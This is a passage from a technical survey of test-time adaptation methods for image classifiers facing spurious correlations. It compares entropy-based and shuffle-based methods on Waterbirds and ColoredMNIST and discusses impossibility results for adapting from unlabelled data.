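The evidence for this rule came from ImageNet images with added noise. When Niu, Wu and colleagues adapted a network to different portions of these images, the low-entropy images helped most and those with very high entropy could do harm. Noise makes a network both unsure and inaccurate, so confidence is a reasonable guide there. SAR's filter, which Niu and colleagues designed to prevent collapse, also uses entropy. Neither rule depends on which feature produced a prediction.

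The usual threshold is 0.4 times the highest possible entropy. With two classes, that lets through predictions with more than about 92% confidence. The filter would drop the original duck on grass, which the model classifies as a landbird with 73% confidence. In this mild case, the filter stops the background weight from growing faster than the shape weight, because the remaining pictures raise both equally.

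It stops working when the model relies more on the background. With weights of 1 and 4, the duck on grass scores −3, and the model is wrong with 95% confidence. This picture passes the filter and moves each weight by 0.136 in the wrong direction. The duck on water scores 5 and raises both weights by only 0.033, because the model is already almost certain. Even after EATA's weighting, which slightly favours the duck on water, the misclassified picture changes the weights about 3.5 times as much.

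Real networks seem closer to this second case. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* notes that predictions on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds are mostly near-certain, because the tasks are simple. It also tested adding EATA's filter and weighting to Tent, without the rest of EATA. This raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 43.1% to 47.4%, but did not help on Waterbirds, where the score went from 55.3% to 54.9%.

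The full methods did no better. Worst-group accuracy in that comparison was 64.9% without adaptation, and it fell to 54.1% with Tent, 53.4% with SAR and 52.4% with EATA. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case.

The other parts of these methods do not address the problem either. EATA skips images whose predictions resemble its running average, but predictions can be identical for different reasons. It also penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the source data. This can slow the growth of a spurious weight but also keeps the model close to the source model, which already relied on the background. SAR's search for stable low entropy does not rule out a very large background weight.

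*Adapt in the Wild*, the 2025 successor to SAR, still treats low-entropy images as the reliable ones and adds further protection against collapse. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* instead raises the entropy of predictions that it classifies as overconfident mistakes.

MEMO requires a model to give the same answer for altered copies of an image. This does not prevent the model from relying on the background, because the alterations leave the bird and its background together, and the model can give the same wrong answer for every copy. In the same comparison, MEMO lowered worst-group accuracy to 50.5%.

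### What new feature statistics can and cannot change

BN_Adapt does not learn from predictions, so it avoids this feedback, but it cannot reduce the reliance on the background. Suppose both classes and both backgrounds are equally common in training and in the target. Shape and background then each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both datasets. Only the correlation between them has changed, and batch normalisation treats each feature separately, so the recomputed statistics equal the old ones. The weights are still 1 and 2, and the model still classifies the duck on grass as a landbird.

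In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, recomputing the normalisation statistics on the test pictures lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. This is probably because the mix of backgrounds changes along with the correlation. Only about a quarter of the training pictures have a water background, compared with half of the test pictures. The average background feature therefore moves towards "water", and re-centring subtracts that movement from every picture. This makes the model less likely to recognise any waterbird, and those on land have no water behind them to offset the effect. It is the same error as subtracting the wrong mean during the migration. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on Waterbirds.

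Tent, EATA and SAR all recompute the statistics in a network with batch normalisation, so their losses of 11 to 13 points on Waterbirds combine the effects of new statistics and entropy minimisation. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, Tent with resets between batches did almost exactly as badly as recomputing the statistics alone. Much of the damage may therefore come from the new statistics rather than from entropy minimisation.

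ColoredMNIST provides cleaner evidence that learning from predictions can strengthen a spurious correlation. SHOT keeps the old statistics and learns from pseudo-labels. Its online version raised the error from 85.6% to 89.7%, even though an oracle chose when to stop. If the colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, as in the original test set, a classifier that used only colour would have an error of 90%, almost the same as SHOT's error after adaptation.

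### Why did T3A and TTT do better on Waterbirds?

Zhao and colleagues found that only T3A and TTT consistently reduced the worst-group error on Waterbirds. Neither method recomputes batch statistics, which removes one source of harm. Other factors must also matter, because MEMO does not recompute these statistics in the benchmark either, and it increased the worst-group error. The benchmark measures errors but does not test their causes, so the rest of the explanation is inference.

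T3A sets each class's new weights to the average features of the examples predicted to be in that class. In the duck example, the model assigns every picture with water to "waterbird". Half of these show ducks (1, 1) and half show landbirds (−1, 1), so their average is (0, 1) and the new classifier would give shape no weight.

But on Waterbirds, the model was right about 71% of the time before adaptation, even in the worst group. Suppose the four groups are equally common, and the model correctly classifies 71% of the birds on conflicting backgrounds and all of the others. The average for "waterbird" is then 0.71 for shape and 0.29 for background, which gives shape more than twice the weight of background. Averaging therefore strengthens whichever feature already decides most of the conflicting cases, much as in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

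This would also explain why T3A raised the error to 88.1% on ColoredMNIST, where the model initially misclassifies most conflicting cases. SHOT, which also averages features by predicted class, shows the same pattern, with a modest gain on Waterbirds and a loss on ColoredMNIST. However, T3A keeps the images with the lowest entropy, and these were the least reliable ones in the worst group, which counts against the explanation.

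TTT trains on known rotation angles instead of the model's predictions, so it never uses a mistaken "landbird" prediction as a label. It also performed best on ColoredMNIST, which fits the idea that learning from predictions is part of why adaptation strengthens a spurious correlation.

The rotation task may also help because a red digit is equally red at every angle, so the network has to learn rotation from shape rather than colour. This benefit is less clear for Waterbirds, where a horizon or a row of tree trunks also shows which way up a picture is, so the task could strengthen background features as well. TTT updates only the shared layers, so the final classification layers keep any weight they gave to colour. This may be why the error on ColoredMNIST was still worse than guessing.

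Waterbirds images are composites, so an experimenter could directly test whether T3A or TTT reduces reliance on the background. The experimenter could paste the same bird onto land and water and measure the difference in score, before and after adaptation. If adaptation reduces reliance on the background, that difference should shrink relative to the difference between a waterbird and a landbird on the same background.

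## Can newer methods handle spurious correlations at test time?

Unlike a classifier's confidence, altering the picture can show which feature produced its answer. If a model still answers "landbird" after software has scrambled the bird's shape, the answer cannot have depended much on the shape. DeYO and DualTTA use tests of this kind to choose which pictures to learn from, and both raise worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. TTLSA instead leaves the network unchanged and re-estimates how often each class appears with each background.

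### Learning only from answers that depend on shape

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", cuts an image into a 4×4 grid and shuffles the patches. This breaks up the bird but keeps local colours and textures, so much of the evidence for water or grass survives. If $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts for image $x$, and $x'$ is the shuffled copy, DeYO measures how far the probability of that class falls:

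$$d(x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x')$$

DeYO minimises entropy by adjusting the normalisation layers, as Tent does, but only on images with low enough entropy whose predicted class loses enough probability when the image is shuffled. Among these, it gives more weight to images with larger falls in probability and lower entropy. The shuffled copies need only an extra forward pass, and in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, DeYO took 114 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 86 for Tent and 123 for SAR.

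On ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, the threshold for $d$ is 0.5. A fall of more than 50 points always takes the predicted class's probability below 50%. Both datasets have two classes, so DeYO learns only from pictures whose predicted label flips when the patches move.

The two-feature classifier, with a weight of 1 on shape and 2 on background, shows why this helps. Suppose shuffling sets the shape feature to zero and leaves the background alone:

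| Picture | Model's answer | Probability before | Probability after | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | Waterbird (right) | 95% | 88% | No |
| Duck on grass | Landbird (wrong) | 73% | 88% | No |
| Very clear duck on grass (shape 2.5) | Waterbird (right) | 62% | 12% | Yes, just |

The answer can flip only if the background alone favours the other class, so shape must have outweighed background in the original picture. Lowering the model's entropy on such a picture always raises the shape weight and lowers the background weight. With a learning rate of 1, two steps on the very clear duck raise the shape weight from 1 to 1.85 and lower the background weight from 2 to 1.66, and the ordinary duck on grass then gets the right label too. But DeYO needs some pictures of this kind to start from. If the background decided every answer, no picture would pass and DeYO would never update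 the model.

The example also suggests that DeYO's entropy filter hinders adaptation. The filter's usual limit is half the maximum entropy, which with two classes requires about 89% confidence, so it would exclude the very clear duck, which has 62%. In experiments on Waterbirds, DeYO's worst-group accuracy was 73.1% with the filter and 76.0% without it, and the paper's ColoredMNIST experiments don't use the filter. Ranking the worst group's predictions by $d$ instead of entropy also reduced the average error among the most trusted predictions from 56.3% to 14.8%.

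### Adding a change of style

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (April 2026) introduced DualTTA, which keeps the shuffling test and adds one in which the prediction should stay the same. Early in the network, the mean and standard deviation of each channel mostly reflect an image's colour, texture and contrast. DualTTA adds random noise to these two numbers, scaled to how much they vary across the batch. This leaves the image's layout unchanged, and the rest of the network then classifies the result.

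An answer that depends on the object should survive the change of style but not the shuffling. DualTTA treats answers with the opposite pattern as likely errors:

| | Style change lowers the probability by less than 0.7 | Style change lowers it by more than 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shuffling lowers the probability by more than 0.4** | Likely correct: lower the entropy | Ignore |
| **Shuffling lowers it by less than 0.4** | Ignore | Likely error: raise the entropy |

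Writing $D^+$ and $D^-$ for the likely correct and likely wrong images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for their weights, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{x\in D^+}\alpha(x)H(x)-\tfrac12\sum_{x\in D^-}\beta(x)H(x)$$

The minus sign reverses Tent's update, so when the model classifies a duck on grass as a landbird, the update now lowers the background weight and raises the shape weight. But the reversed update only lowers the model's confidence in its answer. It doesn't supply the right one, and it does harm if the original answer was correct. On 50,000 noisy ImageNet images, 71% of the predictions in the likely correct group were right and 82% of those in the likely wrong group were wrong, so a fair number of updates still go in the wrong direction.

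Removing the shuffling test lowered DualTTA's accuracy the most. Average accuracy on ColoredMNIST was 82.1% with the full method, 80.7% without the entropy-raising step, 79.2% without the style test and 74.6% without the shuffling test. DualTTA also adapted to 33.1% of the ColoredMNIST images, compared with 18.8% for DeYO, and a slightly higher share of its choices were right.

The style test seems better suited to ColoredMNIST than to Waterbirds. A digit's colour depends almost entirely on channel averages, so changing those averages is a direct test of whether the model relied on colour. The water and woodland backgrounds in Waterbirds also differ in layout, which the style change doesn't affect.

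### The scores, and what they can be compared with

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* ran all the methods on the same networks, with these accuracies:

| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.5% | 20.1% | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| Tent | 56.5% | 9.0% | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| SAR | 58.1% | 11.8% | 82.9% | 53.6% |
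| EATA | 60.7% | 17.6% | 80.7% | 52.2% |
| DeYO | 78.0% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% |

On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy by almost two points but lowered worst-group accuracy by eight, a loss that anyone monitoring only the average would miss. DeYO and DualTTA improved both measures on both datasets, and more than tripled worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST.

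DualTTA's lead over DeYO on Waterbirds is half a point, which is too small to mean much. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% for DeYO, which is higher than DualTTA's here, but the unadapted network in that paper was also two points better.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those from TTAB, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, where the best method on ColoredMNIST was right only 32.9% of the time, because the tests are different. The unadapted model scored 14.4% in TTAB and averages 63.5% here, probably in part because this average gives equal weight to all four groups, including the two rare ones in which the colour still agrees with the label. The digits here also appear to lack the original dataset's label noise. That noise would have limited a model that used only shape to 75%, and DualTTA scored 82.1%.

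T3A's worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on Waterbirds in TTAB is not directly comparable with DualTTA's 72.5%, because T3A started from a network that already scored 70.9% and had oracle tuning, while DeYO and DualTTA used fixed settings. Neither the DeYO paper nor the DualTTA paper compares its method with T3A or TTT, the two methods that consistently helped on Waterbirds in TTAB. It is therefore unknown whether the newer methods beat them, and running all four from the same network would answer this.

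The fixed settings are not entirely neutral either. DeYO's learning rate was five times higher on Waterbirds than on the other datasets, because so few images pass the filter. The threshold for $d$ matters less within the range 0.2 to 0.7, where worst-group accuracy stayed between 71.7% and 74.8%. A threshold of zero gave 58.8%, which is worse than not adapting.

### Keeping several adapted models

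Even with good selection, the outcome can depend on chance. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on blurred ImageNet images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same in every run, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so entropy would have been a poor way to choose among these runs.

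Their remedy, published in July 2026, is to adapt three copies of the normalisation layers at once and average the predictions. Left alone, the copies tend to drift in the same direction, so the method pushes them apart. In the most successful version, $g_i$ is the gradient of copy $i$'s entropy with respect to the input image, which shows the parts of the image that most affect that copy's confidence. The method minimises

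$$\frac1K\sum_i H(\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j$$

where $K=3$ and the second term penalises copies for responding to the same parts of the image. (The equation as printed has a minus sign there, which would reward similarity, but the text clearly describes a penalty.)

When images arrived one at a time, average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet rose from 44.4% with DeYO to 46.9% on a group-normalised network, and from 60.6% to 63.1% on a vision transformer. Averaging three copies without the penalty gave 62.2% on the transformer, so more than half of the transformer's gain came from averaging. Running the model takes roughly three times as much computation.

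The idea is appealing for spurious correlations because one copy might come to rely on the bird while another relies on the background. But all the copies start from the same biased model, and the method weights them equally in the average, without identifying which one uses the right feature. DeYO and DualTTA do favour one feature, shape, on the assumption that it is the right one.

### What if shape is the wrong feature?

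ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds are favourable tests of that assumption. By design, shape is the reliable feature in both, and the unreliable feature survives shuffling. That feature is colour in ColoredMNIST and background in Waterbirds.

The milder kind of failure occurs when the reliable evidence is local. A model that identified a bird species from the barring on a feather would give the same answer after shuffling, so DeYO would discard the picture even though the answer was right. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* acknowledges this limitation, which may explain DeYO's results on Office-Home, a set of household objects shown in photographs, clip art and other styles. In DualTTA's comparison, DeYO scored 59.1% there, the same as the unadapted model, while plain Tent reached 61.1%. Removing DualTTA's shuffling test lowered its score on this dataset by only 0.3 points, while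 removing its style test lowered it by 1.8.

DeYO fails worse when the *spurious* feature is a shape. Suppose the wardens used the same photographs to train a classifier to label habitats as "water" or "land". The bird would then be the spurious feature. DeYO would still select the pictures where shape outweighed the background in the model's prediction, but those predictions would now be wrong. Every update would strengthen the model's reliance on the bird. Testing this on Waterbirds would be easy, since it needs only a change of labels.

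*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) studied a more realistic case, chest X-rays in which the patient's sex can act as a spurious feature for disease. A simple classifier could recognise sex more reliably than the disease, partly because breasts are often visible. Shuffling would break up the outline of the body as well as the signs of disease, so a large fall in probability would not show which one the model had used.

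Other ways of disturbing the image also rely on assumptions. Covering the centre of the image worked slightly better than shuffling for ranking predictions on Waterbirds, because the birds in that dataset are in the middle. On the reserve's cameras, birds might be anywhere in the frame. To use these methods sensibly, an engineer therefore needs some knowledge of which features are reliable, which is often available but does not come from the unlabelled images.

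### Do these methods survive class-ordered streams?

All three papers test what they call label shift on corrupted ImageNet images, but their streams group images by class, with no lasting change in class frequencies. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* argues that DeYO should perform relatively well on such streams. During a long run of cars, any entropy method strengthens whatever features the cars share. Strengthening car shapes should have little effect on later pictures of birds, which do not have them, but strengthening features of grey roads could affect every picture with a grey background.

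The average accuracies on a group-normalised 50-layer network are hard to reconcile:

| Source | Unadapted | SAR | DeYO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* | 30.6% | 36.3% | 43.9% | |
| *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* | 31.4% | 45.7% | 41.5% | DualTTA 38.9% |
| Shamsi and colleagues | 30.6% | 35.9% | 41.7% | Three copies 43.3% |

In DualTTA's own paper, the older SAR beat DualTTA by almost seven points. In the other two papers, SAR did much worse than DeYO. SAR's score varies by almost ten points between papers, more than the largest gap between adaptation methods in any row of the table, so the ranking of these methods is unsettled. On a vision transformer, DualTTA came first with 63.3%, ahead of SAR with 62.1%.

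All of these methods beat the unadapted network on average, but their accuracy sometimes collapses. The DeYO paper reports 39.7% accuracy on foggy images, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points. Three runs of 59%, 59% and 1% would produce those figures. When Shamsi and colleagues repeated the test, DeYO scored 1.0% on fog, compared with 33.6% for the unadapted network. Their three diversified copies reached 15.8%, still less than half the unadapted network's accuracy.

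On ordinary shuffled streams, DualTTA also lowered the same type of network's accuracy on fog from 34.0% to 20.7%, so class order is not the only cause. The shuffling and style tests evaluate one image at a time, so they cannot directly detect when the model starts giving every image the same answer. They reduce one source of bad updates, but the protections against collapse that SAR and similar methods use are still needed.

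### Re-estimating how classes and backgrounds go together

TTLSA (test-time label-shift adaptation), which Sun and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Invariance*, is meant to help the model use the background correctly, whereas DeYO and DualTTA are meant to make the model ignore it. TTLSA treats the class $y$ and the spurious feature $z$ as a single, larger label. A classifier for the reserve would have four outputs: waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on land and landbird on water.

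Moving the cameras inland changes how common these four combinations are. If the pictures within each combination look the same as before, this is ordinary label shift with four classes, and Bayes' rule corrects for it:

$$p_t(y,z\mid x)\ \propto\ \frac{p_s(y,z\mid x)}{p_s(y,z)}\,p_t(y,z)$$

Summing the results over $z$ gives the probability of each bird. TTLSA estimates the new frequencies $p_t(y,z)$ from unlabelled pictures by expectation-maximisation. These frequencies also determine how common each class is, so the same correction covers correlation shift, label shift or both.

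Suppose waterbirds and landbirds were equally common in training, and 90% of each were on their usual background. A new picture shows an indistinct bird on grass, with a silhouette that is twice as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. In training, 5% of the pictures showed waterbirds on land and 45% showed landbirds on land, so the odds of a waterbird are $2\times5$ to $1\times45$, and the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 18%. A model that ignored the background would give 67%. If the pattern is reversed at test time, so that 45% of the pictures show waterbirds on land and 5% show landbirds on land, the corrected odds are $2\times45$ to $1\times5$, and the probability of a waterbird is 95%.

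The grass has become evidence *for* a waterbird, so a model that ignored it would lose useful information. Sun and colleagues make the same argument about diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare among patients of a certain background should consider this when a test result is ambiguous, as long as the known rate is accurate for the doctor's own patients.

The correction works only if the network recognises shape as well as background. If one combination dominates the training data, the network may learn the shortcut and little else. Sun and colleagues therefore train it as though all the combinations were equally common, then restore the real source frequencies, and finally calibrate the probabilities.

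They tested this on coloured digits, training with a strong correlation between colour and label and then testing on 21 mixes that ran from a perfect correlation through none to a perfect reversal. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The results had three distinct patterns:

- The ordinary model got steadily worse as the target moved away from the training mix.
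- Models trained to ignore colour scored about the same everywhere.
- TTLSA matched those models when colour and label were unrelated, and beat them whenever there was a correlation in either direction.

TTLSA did this with batches of only 64 unlabelled images, and with batches of 512 it came closer to a version that was given the true frequencies. TTLSA can benefit when the colours reverse because it classifies colour and shape separately and can detect the change in how they are paired.

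The results were similar on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where TTLSA again beat the models designed to ignore the spurious feature. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the correlation between effusion and the patient's sex varied between targets. These correlations came from resampling real scans, so the test does not include other differences between hospitals.

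Those differences matter because TTLSA relies on each combination looking the same as in training. Sun and colleagues do not expect it to help with covariate shift such as blur. The method also needs someone to identify the spurious feature in advance and label it in the training data. Hospitals usually record sex and age, but few photo collections have labelled backgrounds. In a preliminary experiment, the method still worked well with up to 90% of these labels missing, though someone must still know which feature to label. Some uses of a patient's sex or race may also be unacceptable or illegal, even if they improve accuracy.

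The correction also does not always improve accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 95.2% with TTLSA and 93.2% with ordinary training. On a set of online comments, where the most common combination became even more common in the test data, TTLSA scored 85.0% and ordinary training 88.0%.

### Is it better to fix the training?

Sun and colleagues also report worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for networks that do not adapt at all:

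| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8% |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss | 88.0% |
| Discarding images until all four groups are the same size | 88.9% |
| TTLSA's balanced training, before any adaptation | 88.4% |

All four are well above the 72% to 74% that DeYO and DualTTA reached by adapting, but the set-ups differ. Sun and colleagues trained their networks with a different recipe and chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, which requires background labels. Ordinary training gave only 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, and between 62.9% and 64.9% in the DeYO and DualTTA papers. On this dataset, the choice of training recipe and stopping point can evidently shift results by more than 20 points, while the best adaptation methods added nine or ten.

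An engineer who can still retrain the model and has even a modest set of pictures with labelled backgrounds should probably start by retraining with them. DeYO and DualTTA make more sense when the model is finished, its training data are unavailable, and shape is known to be the reliable feature.

The two approaches might also work together. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports a small experiment applying the shuffling test during training. After 50 ordinary passes through the Waterbirds training set, the network was trained for another 150 using only images for which shuffling lowered the probability by more than 0.2. This needs no background labels. With this extra training, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 77.7% after DeYO's adaptation and from 52.9% to 58.7% after Tent's. The paper gives no score for the retrained network before adaptation, so the improvement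 may have come entirely from the training.

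## Can unlabelled data show which correction is right?

The repairs for correlation shift all depend on information from outside the test images. DeYO and DualTTA assume that shape is the reliable feature, and TTLSA needs someone to name the unreliable one. A better method might extract this information from the test images, but only if they contain it.

Some adaptation failures are clearly due to a method's design. BN_Adapt, for example, makes the same correction for the migration as for a smeared lens that adds 1.6 to every picture, although a histogram of the feature would distinguish the two. The lens would produce two equal clusters, centred on 3.6 and −0.4, while the migration would produce clusters centred on 2 and −2, with the first nine times as large as the second. Under correlation shift, the unlabelled data may show no such difference.

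### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a classifier trains on coloured digits. Digits 5 to 9 are red and have label 1, and digits 0 to 4 are green and have label 0, so shape and colour both predict the label perfectly. In the target, shape and colour predict different labels for 90% of the images. In the *shape world*, the correct label follows the shape, so a red 3 has label 0. In the *colour world*, it follows the colour, so a red 3 has label 1. The training data and the target images are identical in both worlds.

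Let $d$ be the share of target images whose label differs between the worlds, here 0.9. Any answer to one of these images is wrong in at least one world. Averaging over all the images gives, for every predictor $f$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{shape}}(f)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{colour}}(f)\ \ge\ d$$

A classifier that relies on colour has an error of 90% in the shape world and 0% in the colour world. Tossing a coin on the disputed images gives an error of 45% in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower one.

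Adaptation doesn't change this, because the method updates the model using only the images, and identical images in both worlds produce the same updated model. Lower entropy, better pseudo-labels or a shuffling test can reduce error in one world only by increasing it in the other.

Even when the training correlation is imperfect, as in ColoredMNIST, two test sets can have the same images but need different corrections. In the original test set, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 10%. Flipping every test label without changing the images makes shape agree 25% of the time and colour 90%, which is how often colour agreed in the second training set. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, swapping the frozen model's two answers would have cut its error on the original test set from 85.6% to 14.4%. With flipped labels, the same swap would raise its error from 14.4% to 85.6%.

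*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a spurious hypothesis as one that is optimal on the training distribution but not on the target. Which feature counts as spurious therefore depends on the target labels.

### What labels add

The bound also applies to tuning without labels, because any score computed from the training data and the target images is the same in both worlds. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the source data, the target images and the stated assumptions together determine the target's $p(y\mid x)$. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best predictor.

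In the two-world example, no label-free score can show which correction is right. Shamsi and colleagues observed a weaker obstacle, in which five runs of DeYO reached almost the same entropy but very different accuracies. The runs had found different models, with adapted parameters about 0.5 apart on average and about 0.9 from the starting point. Entropy could not rank these models, but another label-free score might have.

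True labels show which correction is right, and one label on a red 3 is enough. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the oracle results in TTAB, so the methods themselves are responsible for the failures on ColoredMNIST there. The ambiguity would still affect a better-designed method used without labels.

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), trains a network with several output layers, called heads. The heads all fit the labelled source data, but are trained to make predictions on the unlabelled target images that are as statistically independent as possible. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn the animals and another the backgrounds. The unlabelled images show where the heads disagree but not which is right, so a person labels a few of those images to choose between them. In tests where the spurious feature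 matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 target labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. DivDis needs the source data, so it can't be used when only the trained model is available.

The unlabelled images must also include cases where the two rules conflict. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes an experiment on face photographs in which hair colour matched gender perfectly in both the labelled and unlabelled data. The models' pseudo-labels were almost all correct, so nothing in the unlabelled set could steer a model away from relying on hair colour.

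### The older impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled source data as well as unlabelled target data, which is more than most test-time methods have. They considered three assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target.
- **Similar inputs:** any region where two candidate classifiers disagree is about equally common in the source and the target.
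- **A shared solution:** at least one candidate classifier has a low error on both.

Earlier work had shown that the last two together are enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either of them. If covariate shift holds with only one of them, there are source and target inputs for which every learner has, on some labelling, an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

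One of their constructions places the source data on the odd-numbered points of a line, all with label 0, and the target data on the even-numbered points, which might all have label 0 or all have label 1. The covariate shift assumption holds in both cases because no point occurs in both datasets. Classifiers that cut the line at a threshold can also barely distinguish source inputs from target inputs. But nothing in the data favours either labelling, and any predictor's error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%.

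The coloured digits illustrate the other gap. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since training never included a red 3, and each world has a shared solution, either shape or colour. Similarity fails because images on which shape and colour disagree make up none of the source and 90% of the target.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that, for the same inputs, a sensible correction can make every target prediction right or every one wrong, depending on the target labels. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. The candidate classifiers predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, so the classifier predicts 0 throughout the target. Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target moves the cut-off to 1, so the classifier predicts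 1 throughout the target instead. This reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are all 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are all 0.

These theorems concern the worst case, so adaptation may still succeed on particular problems, but success isn't guaranteed. Ben-David and Urner later show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings where most of that data can be unlabelled target examples, so unlabelled data can provably help.

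### Is it even label shift?

Label shift is more hopeful, because an engineer can recover the new class frequencies if each class still looks the same. But that condition is an assumption, and Garg and colleagues give an example in which label shift and covariate shift produce exactly the same inputs.

The best threshold for the reserve's one-feature classifier depends on the type of shift. Under label shift, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.55 during the migration roughly halves the error. Under covariate shift, every feature value would keep the label probabilities it had in training, so 0 would still be the best threshold, and moving it to −0.55 would raise the error from 2.3% to about 3.1%.

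Unlabelled pictures can sometimes rule out label shift, for example if they include a cluster that no mixture of the old classes could produce. The pictures here fit label shift perfectly, but that doesn't confirm that label shift occurred.

Identification is also possible under somewhat weaker conditions. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the classes to change in appearance, as long as every class is reweighted by the same function of the image, taken from a restricted family. Correlation shift generally breaks this condition. For example, when ducks move onto grass and landbirds move to the water, a water background becomes rarer for ducks and more common for landbirds.

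### Can a selector know which method to use?

An engineer may not need to know the labels, only whether to adapt. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, a paper from September, study this narrower problem. A selector chooses from a fixed list of actions, one of which is to keep the source model unchanged. A *world* $\theta$ consists of the target distribution and the way the data arrive, and $\mathcal A^*(\theta)$ is the set of actions with the lowest error in that world. Before choosing, the selector sees some summary of the unlabelled data, such as the average entropy. If $\Theta(Q)$ contains every world in which that summary has the distribution $Q$, the best action is identifiable when

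$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta(Q)}\mathcal A^*(\theta)\neq\varnothing$$

In other words, at least one action must be best in every world that fits the evidence.

Their main impossibility theorem covers two worlds that have the same evidence but different best actions. If both worlds are equally likely, every selector chooses wrongly at least half the time. If a wrong choice always adds at least $\Delta$ to the error, the average extra error is at least $\Delta/2$. In their example, keeping the model gives an error of 56.25% in one world and 21% in the other, while adapting gives 25% and 52.75%. The images have the same distribution in both worlds, so every selector's average error is at least 15.6 percentage points higher than if it always chose the best action. When the evidence differs slightly between the worlds, the bound weakens in proportion to how well the evidence separates them.

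A second theorem concerns re-centring with a small batch. If the class averages are $\pm\mu$, the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and a lens adds $\delta$ to every picture, re-centring on $n$ pictures reduces the error only when $|\delta|$ exceeds about

$$\delta_c(n)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}$$

For the reserve's classifier, with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, this is about 0.28 for 64 pictures. A smaller shift does less harm than the random error in the estimated mean. Jhawar and Wang also prove that re-centring on the true mean always increases the error under label shift from an even split, where only the class frequencies change.

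The experiments used five actions: no adaptation, new normalisation statistics, and the adaptation methods Tent, DeYO and ROID. They compared pairs of streams that contained the same images, either in random order or with images of the same class close together. The best action differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. A selector that ignores order can't account for this difference, and on DomainNet-126 such a selector lost 1.93 points on average compared with the best choice. One that used 11 numbers describing changes along the stream lost 0.03.

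Better evidence therefore solved this problem, which makes it another failure of design. The advantage disappeared when Jhawar and Wang generated more random streams from CIFAR-100-C, so evidence about order is not always better. None of their datasets contains a correlation shift. The general theorem still applies to the shape and colour worlds. If the list includes a good classifier for each world, even the complete set of images does not determine the best action.

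### How quickly can a method recover?

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, a paper from May that appeared at ICML, ask how long adaptation takes when the unlabelled objective is a useful guide. They call this objective $\psi$ the proxy loss (entropy, for Tent) and the error measured with true labels $\ell$ the task loss. Their central assumption is that near the starting model, for constants $\alpha>0$ and $\zeta\ge0$,

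$$\nabla\psi\cdot\nabla\ell\ \ge\ \alpha\|\nabla\ell\|^2-\zeta$$

When $\zeta$ is small, a step that lowers the proxy also tends to lower the task loss, and this tendency is stronger when $\alpha$ is larger.

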